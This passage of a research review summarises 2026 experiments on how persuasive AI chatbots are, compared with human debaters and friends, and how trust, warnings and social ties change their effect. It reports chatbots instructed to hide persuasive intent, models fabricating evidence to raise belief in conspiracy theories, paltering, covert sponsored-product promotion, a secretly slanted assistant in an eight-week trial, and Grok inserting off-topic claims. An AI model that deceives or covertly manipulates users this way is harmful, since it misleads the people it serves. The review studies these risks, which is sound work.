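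| Elite debaters after coaching | About eight more hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching tool let debaters practise against the AI, see how much each of their earlier conversations had changed the other person's view, and read what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made more factual claims, but the improvement in their persuasiveness was too small to distinguish from chance. Across the first two experiments, none of the 275 human persuaders had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average. Among participants who opposed a policy at the start, 48% supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked with a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

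The AI's lead disappeared when it had to write at human speed and length. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI normally produced 294 words in under a second. The researchers slowed the AI to 92 seconds and about 55 words per reply. The estimated difference between it and the coached debaters was then zero, with an interval of about 1.7 points on either side.

Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI is normally more persuasive because it can make more claims. The restrictions cut its claims from about 37 per conversation to 12, and participants felt they had learned less. The average number of claims also explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness across the groups of humans and AIs. However, judging by their figures, the coached debaters made only about five claims per conversation and were as persuasive as the restricted AI was with 12, so they apparently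 persuaded people more per claim. The restrictions also changed both speed and length, so the experiment can't show which mattered more.

The chat interface did not let human persuaders paste in prepared text or start typing before the other person had replied, so they might narrow the gap a little outside the experiment.

Participants were very poor at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with how much participants thought the persuader had lied or made things up. Accurate and inaccurate claims were also about equally associated with persuasion. These results count against the idea that people check evidence as they go and give bad evidence less weight. People may well notice when an argument contradicts itself, but a made-up statistic often has no such visible sign that it is false.

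All the human persuaders were strangers to the people they talked to. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that the AI's advantage may not extend to persuaders whom people already know and trust, and that existing relationships can make text messages unusually effective. Participants could judge a champion debater's five claims only by the claims themselves, whereas someone who hears a claim from her sister also knows how often her sister has been right before. The experiments therefore show that a chatbot is more persuasive in writing than capable strangers, but not whether it would be more persuasive than a friend, who can also bring the subject up again later.

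### From opinions to actions

People can change a survey answer without giving anything up, so in the last of their four experiments Hackenburg and colleagues measured donations instead. Participants talked with either Claude Opus 4.6 or a canvasser from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Those who talked to a canvasser gave about 7 pence more than people who had chatted about something else, and those who talked to Claude gave about 21 pence more.

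Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, tested whether chatbots could get people to sign real petitions on subjects such as electoral reform and the treatment of farmed pigs. They recruited 14,779 UK adults for two experiments and told the chatbot not to reveal that it was trying to persuade anyone. Participants who agreed to sign then had to enter their name and email address on a separate website. Conversations averaging seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

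The chatbots that changed opinions most did not collect the most signatures. Chatbots instructed to give information about the issue produced some of the largest changes in opinion but the smallest increase in signing, at 16 percentage points. The largest increase, 24 points, came from letting the chatbot mix several techniques, such as asking people to plan exactly when they would act. The correlation between effects on opinions and on signing was close to zero in both experiments, but it was based on 15 versions of the chatbot in one and eight in the other, too few to rule out a moderate relationship.

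Hackenburg and colleagues also found that opinions changed mostly among people who did not yet support the petition, while signing increased mostly among people who already did. Like-minded friends would offer little protection against the increase in signing. They make someone's opinion harder to change, but a supporter can sign without changing her opinion, and her friends would probably approve.

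Participants also signed and donated before they could talk to anyone. A friend might later change a participant's mind back, but the charity would still have the money. Other people have more chance to intervene when the action comes later, as it usually does with voting.

All of these actions had low stakes. Giving away part of an unexpected £1 is a much smaller decision than changing one's vote or refusing a vaccine, and the results may not apply to decisions that people would normally discuss with their family first.

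### Promoting and debunking conspiracy theories

Conspiracy theories are a better test than policy issues of whether chatbots can make people's beliefs less accurate. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), a longer version of the study of conspiracy beliefs mentioned in the first section, reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A chatbot then argued for or against it, and participants rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

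GPT-4o with its safeguards removed raised belief in a conspiracy theory by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 points when it argued against. With its safeguards in place, it had similar effects, raising belief by 11.9 points and lowering it by 12.9. One participant's belief that the government was spreading chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour rose from 49 to 99 after GPT-4o supplied invented evidence.

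The averages don't show that large changes in belief were more common after debunking than after promotion. With the unguarded model, 16% of people who heard the case against their theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. Promotion made many people slightly more inclined to believe, while debunking led a smaller number to give up most of their belief. But participants rated the promoting chatbot's arguments as stronger and said it gave them more new information. Their trust in AI also rose more after talking with the promoting chatbot than with the debunking one, so being misled did not make them warier of the next conversation.

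When Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, the effect of promoting the theory fell to 4.6 points, while the effect of debunking it stayed at about 11. In roughly 15% of the conversations where the model was supposed to promote the theory, it did not, and often argued against it. In the rest, it could still mislead people by choosing true facts and leaving out their context, a practice known as paltering. Friends and fact-checkers would find this harder to correct because no single statement is false.

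After the promoting conversations, the researchers told participants that the AI might have lied to them, and a second chatbot rebutted the first one's false claims one by one. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points and ended 5.8 points lower than at the start. The participant with the theory about aircraft finished at 10. False beliefs that a chatbot has just created are therefore quite easy to correct under ideal conditions, but a friend would rarely have such conditions. The second chatbot had the full transcript and replied within minutes to someone who had just learned that the first one might have deceived them.

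### What people would pass on

In the fourth experiment, Costello and colleagues tested four more recent models and gave all of them permission to invent evidence. They also asked participants to write a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and to say how likely they would be to share it publicly. For ethical reasons, nobody posted anything. The table shows the results for models told to promote the theory.

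| Model | False claims | Change in belief (points) | Change in share who would post in favour (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 41% | +23.2 | +8.8 |
| Grok 4 | 82% | +20.9 | +8.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89% | +16.1 | +4.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4% | −14.0 | −20.8 |

GPT-5.2 mostly did not follow the instruction and argued against the theory. The other three models raised belief considerably, but none produced a statistically significant increase in posting. Debunking had a much larger effect on posting. Averaged over the four models, it cut the share of people who would post in favour of their theory by 23.9 percentage points and raised the share who would post against it by 22.2 points.

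GPT-5.2's refusals exaggerate this contrast because they count as failed attempts at promotion. Among conversations in which the model followed its instructions, debunking changed posts about three times as much as promotion did. Beliefs moved by similar amounts in both directions, so differences in persuasion cannot explain the gap.

Costello and colleagues think people are more careful about what they say in public than about what they believe. Most people don't want to spread falsehoods, and doing so can lose them other people's respect. A participant whose belief in a theory has risen from 50 to 70 may find it plausible but still not want to endorse it publicly. Debunking gives people a reason to stay quiet about a theory or to post against it, and neither carries much risk. The gap was just as large among people whose own belief had not moved toward the AI's side. This fits the explanation,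 because something other than being convinced must have changed their posts. But the experiment did not measure whether participants feared for their reputations, so the explanation remains a reasonable guess.

If people behave the same way outside the experiment, false beliefs from chatbots should spread less through conversation than accurate ones. That would limit, but not eliminate, the kind of two-step flow in which viewers of partisan television passed its slant on to others. If the increase of 8 or 9 percentage points is real, roughly one more person would be willing to post for every 11 or 12 conversations.

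If the same caution leads a misled user to keep a dubious new belief to herself, she doesn't mislead her friends, but they can't correct her. Concern for reputation would then protect the people around her better than it protects her. Much depends on whom she is talking to. A public post may reach sceptical colleagues, while a remark to a brother who shares her suspicions carries little risk to her reputation, but he is also the person least likely to object.

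### The conditions behind these numbers

All of these effects depend on participants' attention, which the researchers paid for. In the experiments with debaters and canvassers on policy issues, the typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that people who would not choose to take part might respond differently. Reaching more people can easily matter more than persuading each person more strongly. With GPT-4.5, the conversation was about 1.5 times as persuasive as the written message, so a campaign would change more opinion in total with the message if it could reach more than 1.5 times as many people that way.

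Participants also rarely chose the topic. In the policy experiments, the researchers or the debaters picked it, and many participants may never have thought much about it. The AI's lead over human persuaders was larger among people who knew less about the issue, so assigned topics may make chatbots look more persuasive than they would be on topics people care about. But someone who chooses to ask a chatbot about an issue may be unsure and looking for an answer, which could make them easier to persuade than a participant with no interest in the topic.

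The conversation also had to last long enough for the claims to accumulate. Someone who asks one question about a ballot measure and then leaves gets only a fraction of the argument. The restricted AI's results suggest that a chatbot limited to short, slow replies is no more persuasive than a good human debater.

Finally, the participant was alone with the chatbot. A friend beside her might have told her to stop and look something up, or made her more sceptical. But 37 claims in 14 minutes is about one every 23 seconds, and the friend could not have checked them that fast either.

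## Experiments on whether ties or trust reduce a chatbot's effect

Friends who are absent from a conversation with a chatbot might still influence it through the beliefs they share with the participant. *Just the Facts* tests this unusually directly. In the second of its two experiments, Costello and colleagues recruited 903 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory and asked them to indicate, on a slider from 0 to 100, whether people close to them had said they agreed with it. They then randomly assigned participants to three groups. One group discussed the theory with GPT-5.2, which argued against it. Another read a single message in which the model answered their stated reasons for believing. The comparison group chatted about firefighters, the medical system, or cats and dogs.

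Participants began fairly sure of their theories, at about 81 on the 100-point scale. Belief fell by 14.6 points after the conversation and 11.8 points after the single message, compared with 1.4 points in the comparison group.

### Beliefs that friends share

The next table shows how much further belief fell than in the comparison group, for theories that few or many of the participant's friends shared. "Few" and "many" mean one standard deviation (27 points on the slider) below and above the average.

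| | Few friends agree | Many friends agree | Change per SD of agreement (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 14.3 points | 10.7 points | −1.8 (−4.8 to 1.2) |
| Single message | 13.3 points | 6.0 points | −3.7 (−6.5 to −0.8) |

The conversation had a somewhat smaller effect on beliefs that more friends shared, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The interval still allows very different conclusions. The conversation's average effect in this analysis was 12.5 points. At one end of the interval, each additional standard deviation of agreement removes 4.84 points, or 39% of that average. At the other end it adds 1.21 points, or 10%. Applied to the two kinds of belief, these limits give:

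| | Few friends agree | Many friends agree |
|---|---|---|
| Most resistance the interval allows | 17.3 points | 7.7 points |
| Best estimate | 14.3 points | 10.7 points |
| Least resistance the interval allows | 11.3 points | 13.7 points |

So friends' agreement might more than halve the conversation's effect or leave it unchanged. The best estimate is closer to Hyman's prediction than to the weighted-average model's, but the experiment was too small to distinguish between them.

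Costello and colleagues also report a Bayes factor, which measures how much better one hypothesis predicts the data than another. It favours "no interaction" by almost seven to one. However, "no interaction" would do well in this comparison even if friends' agreement made a modest difference, because the alternative hypothesis allowed for very large differences. Under that hypothesis, a change of 20 points per standard deviation would be unremarkable, although the whole effect was only 12.5 points.

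Among people who heard the chatbot's argument, those with more widely shared beliefs ended up about 5.2 points higher per standard deviation than others who had started at the same level. In the comparison group, who chatted about firefighters or cats, the gap was about 3.4 points. Shared beliefs were apparently steadier from one rating to the next, whatever the chatbot talked about. Only the remaining 1.8 points can count as resistance to the argument. Without the comparison group, friends would have looked almost three times as influential.

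The conversation weakened shared beliefs too. Among the 229 participants at 80 or above on the slider, it lowered belief by 7.3 points more than the harmless chat did, with an interval of roughly 3 to 12. Costello and colleagues think this answers the strongest version of the worry that laboratory studies isolate people from the networks that reinforce their beliefs. The result does counter the claim that argument cannot move such people. However, participants gave their second rating before they could talk to the friends who agreed with the theory, and Festinger expected a group to pull a member back when they talked.

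The effect of the single message fell by more than half between the two kinds of belief, and that drop is statistically significant on its own. Perhaps people who have often discussed a theory with friends have ready replies to a message, and a chatbot can answer those replies only if the exchange continues. But the difference between the message and the conversation in how much their effects changed was far from statistically significant. Costello and colleagues also chose these tests after collecting the data, and they examined 12 possible moderators for each format. Adjusting for 12 tests raises the p-value for the single message from 0.01 to about 0.13, which is no longer significant.

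Two features of the design limit what it can show about protection. The slider measures how widely a belief is shared, so the experiment cannot show whether lonely people are easier to persuade. The chatbot also argued for the truth, so friends who shared a participant's belief were mostly helping that person stay wrong. To study protection from deception, researchers would need participants who hold an accurate belief, friends who share it and a chatbot that argues against it. Friends might offer more protection in that case because they could have good reasons for the belief, or less because people seldom practise defending things that nobody around them disputes.

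### Whether friends lack the evidence

Friends' agreement may do so little to preserve a belief because it rarely comes with much evidence, whereas the chatbot supplies plenty. The other experiment in *Just the Facts*, with 1,290 believers and an earlier GPT-4 model, supports the second half of this explanation. Costello and colleagues changed one feature of the conversation at a time to see which changes weakened its effect.

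| Version of the conversation | Fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 |
| The AI has to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| The AI keeps its replies short | 13.8 |
| Participants learn that it is a debate | 11.9 |
| Participants learn that the AI will try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| The AI has to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the last version was clearly weaker than the standard one. Without evidence, the model used analogies and emotional appeals, such as asking participants to think about the victims of the September 11 attacks. It made fewer than one specific factual claim per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions. Two further versions, which changed how the researchers measured belief, made no clear difference either.

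The experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 6 points or more, over half the standard effect, so some of the other changes might have small effects that it missed. The version without evidence also removed several things at once, including facts, sources and logical argument. Still, an analysis of what the chatbot wrote also suggests that evidence matters. Participants changed their minds more when the chatbot's first message relied more on facts and reasoned rebuttal or cited more sources and experts. Rapport was almost unrelated to belief change.

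The rapport in this experiment came from a chatbot that participants had met a few minutes earlier. Three kind messages from a stranger are a poor substitute for twenty years of friendship, so the result doesn't show that a friend's warmth is useless. This limit matters because friends are usually better at building rapport than at citing engineering reports.

If ordinary critics lack good evidence, having argued with them should do little to prepare someone for the chatbot. In the second experiment, participants rated how far they agreed that they had heard many arguments against their theory and had discussed it with people who disagreed. The conversation lowered belief by 13.8 points among people with little exposure to counterarguments and by 12.4 among people with a lot, a difference well within chance. Costello and colleagues suggest that the objections people meet on their own are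 usually generic and scattered, while the chatbot's are detailed and fitted to the particular theory. Earlier exposure could also have helped the chatbot, for example by making some people doubt their theory already. The measure was also limited to how much counterargument participants remembered.

One result does not fit this explanation well. Some participants said that the arguments they had heard against their theory were weak or unconvincing. If the only problem were that critics had argued poorly, good evidence should have been new to these people and moved them more than others. Instead, it moved them 9.4 points, compared with 16.4 points among those who found the arguments they had heard more convincing. Perhaps they dismiss any evidence against what they believe. Their theories may also have been closer to the truth, in which case the counterarguments really were weak. The result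 could also be due to chance, because it is not statistically significant after adjusting for the number of tests.

Costello and colleagues think people might be about as effective as the AI if they could supply comparable evidence. They cite an experiment by Esther Boissin and colleagues in which participants changed their beliefs by similar amounts whether they thought they were talking to an AI or to a human expert. This suggests that the words matter more than the supposed speaker, but an AI wrote them in both cases. A real friend would have to know the evidence or find it. Friends know more than any chatbot about some questions, such as how a school board member treats parents at meetings, but they will probably have to look up the melting point of steel, and many will ask a chatbot.

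### Trust in the chatbot

Costello and colleagues found clearer evidence that trust in AI changes a chatbot's effect. Before the conversation, participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that they "generally trust new AI technologies like ChatGPT". The researchers combined their second experiment with two they had published in 2024, for a total of 2,594 participants in treatment and comparison groups. The chatbot lowered belief by 10.7 points among people one standard deviation below average in trust, and by 17.4 points among people one standard deviation above.

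Distrust somewhat reduced the chatbot's effect, but people with little trust in AI still changed their beliefs a lot. Because the chatbot was correcting false beliefs, distrust also left their beliefs less accurate than they could have been.

This analysis also shows how cautiously to treat the uncertain result on friends. In the second experiment alone, trust in AI looked as unimportant as friends' agreement:

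| | Change in effect per SD | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Friends' agreement, second experiment | −1.8 points | −4.8 to 1.2 |
| Trust in AI, second experiment | 1.9 points | −1.2 to 5.0 |
| Trust in AI, three experiments | 3.4 points | 2.0 to 4.7 |

The evidence on trust became convincing only when the sample was almost five times as large. Friends' agreement has not been retested in a larger sample, because the 2024 experiments have no equivalent data on it. If the true effect of friends' agreement is 1.8 points per standard deviation, researchers would need roughly 3,100 people in the conversation and comparison groups to have an 80% chance of detecting it, but the second experiment had 539.

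Trust was also a strong predictor of self-reported opinion change in Talk2AI, an Italian project in which people had a ten-turn conversation with the same chatbot once a week for four weeks. Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues (2026), in *Talk2AI*, assigned each participant one of four models and one of three topics: climate change, anxiety about mathematics, or health misinformation. Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*, analysed answers from the 770 people who completed all four sessions and passed the data checks. Trust in language models was the best predictor of how much people said the conversations had changed their views. More agreeable and extraverted people also reported more change, as did people who enjoy thinking hard.

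The study relied on participants' own reports of change and had no comparison group. Someone with a favorable view of chatbots might give high ratings for both trust and influence. More than two thirds of the people who registered were not in the final sample, and those who kept coming back may have liked the chatbot more. Participants' confidence in their original arguments changed little over the four weeks.

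Talk2AI recorded one fact about participants' social lives, the number of people in their household. Carrillo and colleagues included it in their statistical models but did not name it as a trait that makes people susceptible. Household size is a crude measure of close ties, because someone who lives alone may see friends every day. Extraverts tend to have more friends, so if isolation made people much easier to persuade, we might expect extraverts to report less change than others, but they reported more.

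The measured characteristics together explained only about 17% of the variation in reported opinion change. Adding lasting differences between individuals raised this to 55%. Some people were consistently more persuadable than others for reasons the researchers did not measure, which could include close ties.

The 12 moderators that Costello and colleagues tested also exclude loneliness, number of close ties and institutional trust. They include friends' agreement, trust in AI, past arguments, the strength and importance of the belief, and characteristics such as age, education, religion and party. The experiments give one indirect hint about institutional trust. Conspiracy believers tend to distrust official bodies, yet conversations that cited more sources and experts, including the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, were associated with larger falls in belief. Distrust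 of an institution may therefore do little to stop its findings from persuading someone when a chatbot presents them.

### Labels that name the source

People differ in many ways besides how much they trust AI, so the results above cannot show that trust itself makes a chatbot more persuasive. Researchers can test this more directly by changing what participants believe about the chatbot while keeping the chatbot itself the same.

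Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026), in *The persuasive power of large language models*, told 403 Americans that they would talk with a new model, either DiscoveryAI from an American company or ZhengheAI from a Chinese one. Everyone actually talked with GPT-4o, which argued against their position on government surveillance or on whether social media makes people stupid. Participants moved by about 10 points on average, and the label made no reliable difference. The researchers kept only people who could recall the model's name and country afterwards, so participants had noticed the label.

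The label did affect trust. Before the conversation, participants rated the "Chinese" model just as competent but lower on what Liu and colleagues call human-like trust, which includes whether it seems to care about users and act with integrity. This suggests that people trust a rival country's AI less but accept its arguments anyway.

The drop in trust was small, however, about a quarter of a standard deviation. If trust mattered as much as it did in the conspiracy experiments, where one standard deviation corresponded to 3.4 points, this drop would reduce persuasion by less than 1 point, which an experiment with 403 people could not detect. The study is good evidence that a foreign label does not drastically reduce persuasion, but weaker evidence that trust is irrelevant.

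People's attachment to their own country seemed to matter more than the chatbot's country. People high in collective narcissism, an inflated view of their nation's greatness combined with sensitivity to criticism of it, changed their minds less whichever country the chatbot was labelled as coming from. Liu and colleagues had not predicted this relationship, and it was weak. It still suggests that some group loyalties make people harder to persuade in general without helping them identify suspicious sources.

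Trust in a chatbot may also consist of separate attitudes. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) found that emotional trust in a chatbot and trust in its competence predicted its measure of persuasion in opposite directions. In the study by Liu and colleagues, the same split appeared among people who discussed surveillance with the "Chinese" model: those who thought it more competent moved further, while those who trusted its intentions more moved less. This happened in only one of four groups, and the researchers had not planned the comparison, so it may not replicate. Still, a single question about trust in AI could easily combine two attitudes that relate to persuasion in opposite ways.

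### Warnings of bias and of persuasion

A party label might have a stronger effect than a national one, because people rely heavily on party cues. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) tested this in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* with 2,144 Americans who held an economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT, instructed not to invent evidence, tried to persuade them of the economists' view.

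Before the chat, one group of participants read that the model's training data leaned towards the other party's sources. A second group read the same text plus true information about the political donations and statements of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and saw a photograph of him with either Donald Trump or Nancy Pelosi. A third group read only that AI systems can have biases and that their developers try to correct them, and a fourth read nothing.

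The stronger party warning reduced the change in belief by 28%, and the milder one by 23%. The general warning had almost no effect. Among people who saw no warning, 34% gave up their misconception completely, compared with 22% of those who saw the photograph.

Participants who received the stronger warning wrote more during the chat and argued back more. This apparent vigilance helped them keep a mistaken belief. The chatbot made the same kind of arguments in every group, so the warning made people resist good arguments because of who seemed to be making them. Zaller would have expected this mainly from well-informed people, but DiGiuseppe and Robison found no sign that the warning worked better on participants who said they knew more about the subject. This is probably because the warning told everyone which way the chatbot leaned, so nobody needed political knowledge to work it out.

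A warning can reduce a chatbot's effect without mentioning a party. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) showed people a few sentences saying that language models can sound confident while being wrong, can have motives other than accuracy and may present only one side of an issue. In one experiment, GPT-4.1 then argued with 1,992 Americans about housing policy. In another, Grok 4.5 argued with 1,216, each about one of 15 political questions. Across both experiments combined, warnings cut the change in attitudes by 48%. Telling participants which side the model would take had no detectable further effect.

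The 48% figure is an average of percentage reductions across issues, and people's views moved much more on some issues than on others. When Orchinik and Rand combined the results in points, the reduction was about 2 points on a 100-point scale. Both figures are clearly different from zero, but the percentage makes the reduction sound larger.

The table compares the warnings. For the first two rows, the percentages are conversions of the reported differences in points, with rough intervals.

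| Study | What participants read | Change in persuasion (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Costello and colleagues | The AI will try to change your mind | −16% (−56% to +23%) |
| DiGiuseppe and Robison | AI systems can have biases | −2% (−17% to +12%) |
| DiGiuseppe and Robison | ChatGPT leans towards the other party | −23% (−35% to −9%) |
| DiGiuseppe and Robison | The same, with details about Altman | −28% (−40% to −16%) |
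| Orchinik and Rand | AI can have motives and argue one side | −46% (−58% to −33%) |

The motive described in each warning may explain why some worked and one clearly did not. DiGiuseppe and Robison's general warning presented bias as a flaw that developers were trying to fix, while Orchinik and Rand's described an AI that someone could set up to persuade or manipulate. The statement that the AI would try to change participants' minds also mentioned an aim, but the interval around its effect is so wide that it could have worked nearly as well or not at all. The topics also differed. A warning may have more influence on a political attitude than on a factual belief when the chatbot presents specific evidence, and Orchinik and Rand caution that their result may not extend to conspiracy theories.

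Their warning reduced persuasion but did not reliably lower general trust in AI. In the study by Liu and colleagues, trust fell but persuasion did not clearly decrease. People's general opinion of AI seems to matter less than whether they suspect that the conversation they are having has a purpose.

A friend needs no knowledge of immigration to warn someone that a chatbot may have been told to change their mind, whereas correcting dozens of its claims about immigration takes expertise. The friend could give this warning before the conversation, without knowing what the chatbot will say. But a friend who warns someone off an honest chatbot does the same harm as the party labels did to people with economic misconceptions, and Orchinik and Rand have not yet tested whether their warning weakens accurate arguments as much as misleading ones.

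Timing is another difficulty, because participants read these warnings just before the chat, whereas a friend's remark might come weeks earlier. Such a warning would be even harder to apply to a chatbot like the one Velez and colleagues built for their eight-week trial, which raised its topic only when it could do so without arousing suspicion.

### Teaching people how chatbots work

The effects of training could last longer than those of a warning. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), participants played the part of a language model going through its training. They were then harder for an AI to persuade in several realistic scenarios, though they did not reject everything it suggested. The exercise also raised their scores on an AI literacy questionnaire, but people with higher scores were no less persuadable than others, so the questionnaire did not measure whatever made participants harder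 to persuade.

*Personalized to Persuade* similarly found that people with more AI literacy had less trust in the chatbot's competence, yet literacy did not reliably predict persuasion. Knowing more about AI may therefore not protect people from being persuaded by it.

People also find it hard to notice that a chatbot is biased while they are using it. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) tested chatbots that promoted sponsored products. About 18% of participants detected the bias when the chatbot actively pushed those products, and fewer than 10% did when it was instructed to hide what it was doing. An explicit warning and prominent "Sponsored" labels together raised detection to only 35%. A warning might still make people who miss the bias more careful, since a shopper can be on guard without knowing which product the chatbot is promoting.

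### Talking to a person afterwards

Friends have their best chance to counter a chatbot's influence after the chat, when they can respond to what the person now thinks. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) comes close to testing this. Researchers asked 83 students whether economic growth helps to protect the environment. Each student discussed the question for about five minutes with a GPT-3.5 chatbot that always disagreed, always agreed or gave both sides, then spent about ten minutes typing messages to a human partner, who was in fact a member of the research team following a script.

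| Chatbot | Students who changed their stance | Exchanges with the human partner in which the student agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Always disagreed | 59% | 31% |
| Gave both sides | 31% | 39% |
| Always agreed | 33% | 49% |

The chatbot that disagreed with students changed the most minds, even though students trusted it less than the other two. Each group had fewer than 30 students, so the percentages are rough. About a third of students also changed their stance after talking with a chatbot that agreed with them, which suggests that many had no settled view. A student who went from agreeing to being unsure counted as having changed.

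The chatbot also affected how students treated the next person they talked to. Those who had just spoken to an agreeable chatbot were the most agreeable themselves, even though their human partner kept disagreeing with them. This small study found something closer to greater tolerance of dissent, at least for ten minutes, than to the intolerance people sometimes worry flattering chatbots will cause. If the effect is real and lasts, a friend might find such a user easy to correct. But the students may have said "good point" out of politeness without being convinced.

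The experiment doesn't show whether the human discussion undid the chatbot's influence. Song and colleagues describe some of the changes of opinion as happening in that discussion, but they counted them by comparing students' stances before and after the chatbot. The human partner argued against whatever position the student took, so a student whom the chatbot had won over would have heard the case for her former view. Asking for her opinion again after the discussion would have shown whether she returned to it. That result would still have needed careful interpretation, because the partner was a stranger and the discussion ended only when both of them agreed.

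## Field experiments and what lasts in ordinary life

Song and colleagues had students talk to another person as soon as they finished with the chatbot. In ordinary life, days may pass before the subject comes up again, and the chatbot may never have raised it. Velez and colleagues tested persuasion under conditions much closer to these. Their trial began three months before its last step, the single conversation about a basic income that moved voters by 0.36 SD.

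### Eight weeks with a slanted assistant

The researchers built a chatbot platform with most features of a commercial one, including web search, voice and file uploads, and emailed invitations to 4.97 million registered voters. Fewer than one in a thousand enrolled. Participants spent four weeks getting used to the platform, partly through paid tasks such as planning trips and checking political claims. Those who already used another chatbot could carry over a summary of their preferences. Average trust in the platform rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale over this period.

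In early August 2026, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. One group, with 1,422 people, used a version with a confidential instruction to argue against their view of universal basic income. The other two groups used the ordinary version, and one of them, with 632 people, had the overt conversation at the end. Everyone could earn $4 a week by holding at least ten conversations on any subject.

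Under the instruction, when a conversation touched on jobs, money, taxes, automation or poverty, the chatbot was to explain what a basic income is and add a sentence or two for or against it, no more than once per conversation. Otherwise it was to leave the subject alone. The researchers chose basic income to give this method a good chance of working. Politicians have said little about it, so few Americans are likely to hold firm views, and people often ask chatbots about work and money. On the platform, 4.5% of conversations were about everyday money and work, compared with 0.04% about abortion.

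After eight weeks, people with the slanted version had moved 0.034 SD toward the side it argued, or 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The interval runs from almost exactly zero to 0.069, so the result narrowly passed the researchers' planned one-sided test. In the imagined referendum on a $1,500 payment, the shift was 1 percentage point, compared with 21 for the overt conversation. Surveys during the trial detected no effect in any week and no sign of one building up.

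### Few mentions, and short ones

Velez and colleagues had expected nearly everyone in the slanted group to see a mention of basic income. After five weeks, only a third had. The researchers then gave all three groups a daily economic news story and a list of suggested financial topics, which created more chances to bring it up. By the end, 60% of the slanted group had seen at least one mention. At the earlier pace, reaching that share would have taken another 11 weeks.

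That 60% includes people who saw only a hedged or neutral mention. To estimate the effect on people the chatbot really tried to persuade, the researchers counted conversations in which it argued its assigned side. Among people who took the final survey, the instruction raised the share who had at least one such conversation by 51 percentage points. If it had no effect on anyone else, the whole average shift must come from these people:

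0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.067 SD.

By the researchers' unrounded figures, even people who received the argument moved only 0.068 SD, less than a fifth as far as those who had the overt conversation. Low exposure accounts for a factor of about two in the tenfold gap between the treatments, and the weaker effect on each person reached accounts for the remaining factor of about five.

In a separate survey experiment, the same two models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, moved people's views on basic income by 0.56 and 0.82 SD when they argued openly, so weak models do not explain that factor of five. But in a typical covert conversation the chatbot wrote only 54 words about basic income, compared with 212 in the overt one. Someone who asks for help with a household budget and reads two sentences about basic income has little reason to reply to them, so the chatbot has no objections to answer.

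More of these brief mentions did not seem to make the chatbot more persuasive. The researchers used each person's earlier conversations to predict how many openings that person would give the chatbot. The third with the most predicted openings averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest, but their views moved no further.

Some of the effect may also have faded before the final survey. The average effect was 0.099 SD among people whose conversations had offered an opening in the previous 24 hours, and 0.059 SD among those with an opening in the previous week. This seems to fit Zaller's idea that recent thoughts come to mind more easily, but the evidence is weak. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only about one in nine conversations with an opening, so many of these people had probably heard nothing about it that day. They may also have differed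 from other users in ways the researchers did not measure.

Even though the chatbot was restrained, its users were 0.13 SD more inclined than users of the ordinary version to say that the platform was trying to persuade them, and 0.12 SD more inclined to call it biased. They were also less willing to keep using it and to recommend it to a friend, by 0.11 SD each. They did not send significantly fewer messages during the trial, but the researchers were paying them to use it. A company whose chatbot argued more forcefully would probably persuade more people per conversation, but it might lose users faster.

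The drop in recommendations is the only result in the trial that directly involves friends. If people find a chatbot pushy and don't recommend it, a slanted assistant may reach slightly fewer of their friends.

### What the trial can say about friends

Participants lived among their usual friends and relatives throughout the eight weeks, but the trial cannot show whether those people kept the effect small, because Velez and colleagues did not measure close ties. Four in ten people in the slanted group never saw the message, and those who did usually saw a couple of sentences. With so little persuasion for friends to undo, the effect could have been about this small among people with no friends.

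Measuring social ties would not have helped much either, because the trial might have been too small to detect even complete protection. If friends had cancelled the whole effect for the better-connected half of the sample while the other half moved by 0.068 SD, the interval around the difference would have run from about zero to 0.14 SD. The trial had the same difficulty with trust. The effect was 0.060 SD among people who trusted the platform beforehand and 0.021 SD among those who did not, but a difference of this size could easily arise by chance.

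The effect on each person might also be larger than the trial found if a company slanted its chatbot for everyone, at least on subjects that friends discuss. So few of the people invited took part that hardly any participants could have had friends with the same slanted version. If everyone had that version, many of a user's friends would receive the same nudges, and in the weighted-average model, friends whose views shift in the same direction no longer pull each other back.

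However, slanting a chatbot for everyone makes the slant easier to discover. In May 2025, Elon Musk's chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Users who receive the same odd remark can compare screenshots. Velez and colleagues point out that outside auditors can also detect a change by sending a chatbot the same questions over time. Users may never meet the people who discover the slant, so this protection would help isolated people as much as sociable ones, provided they hear about the discovery.

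### How quickly views drift back

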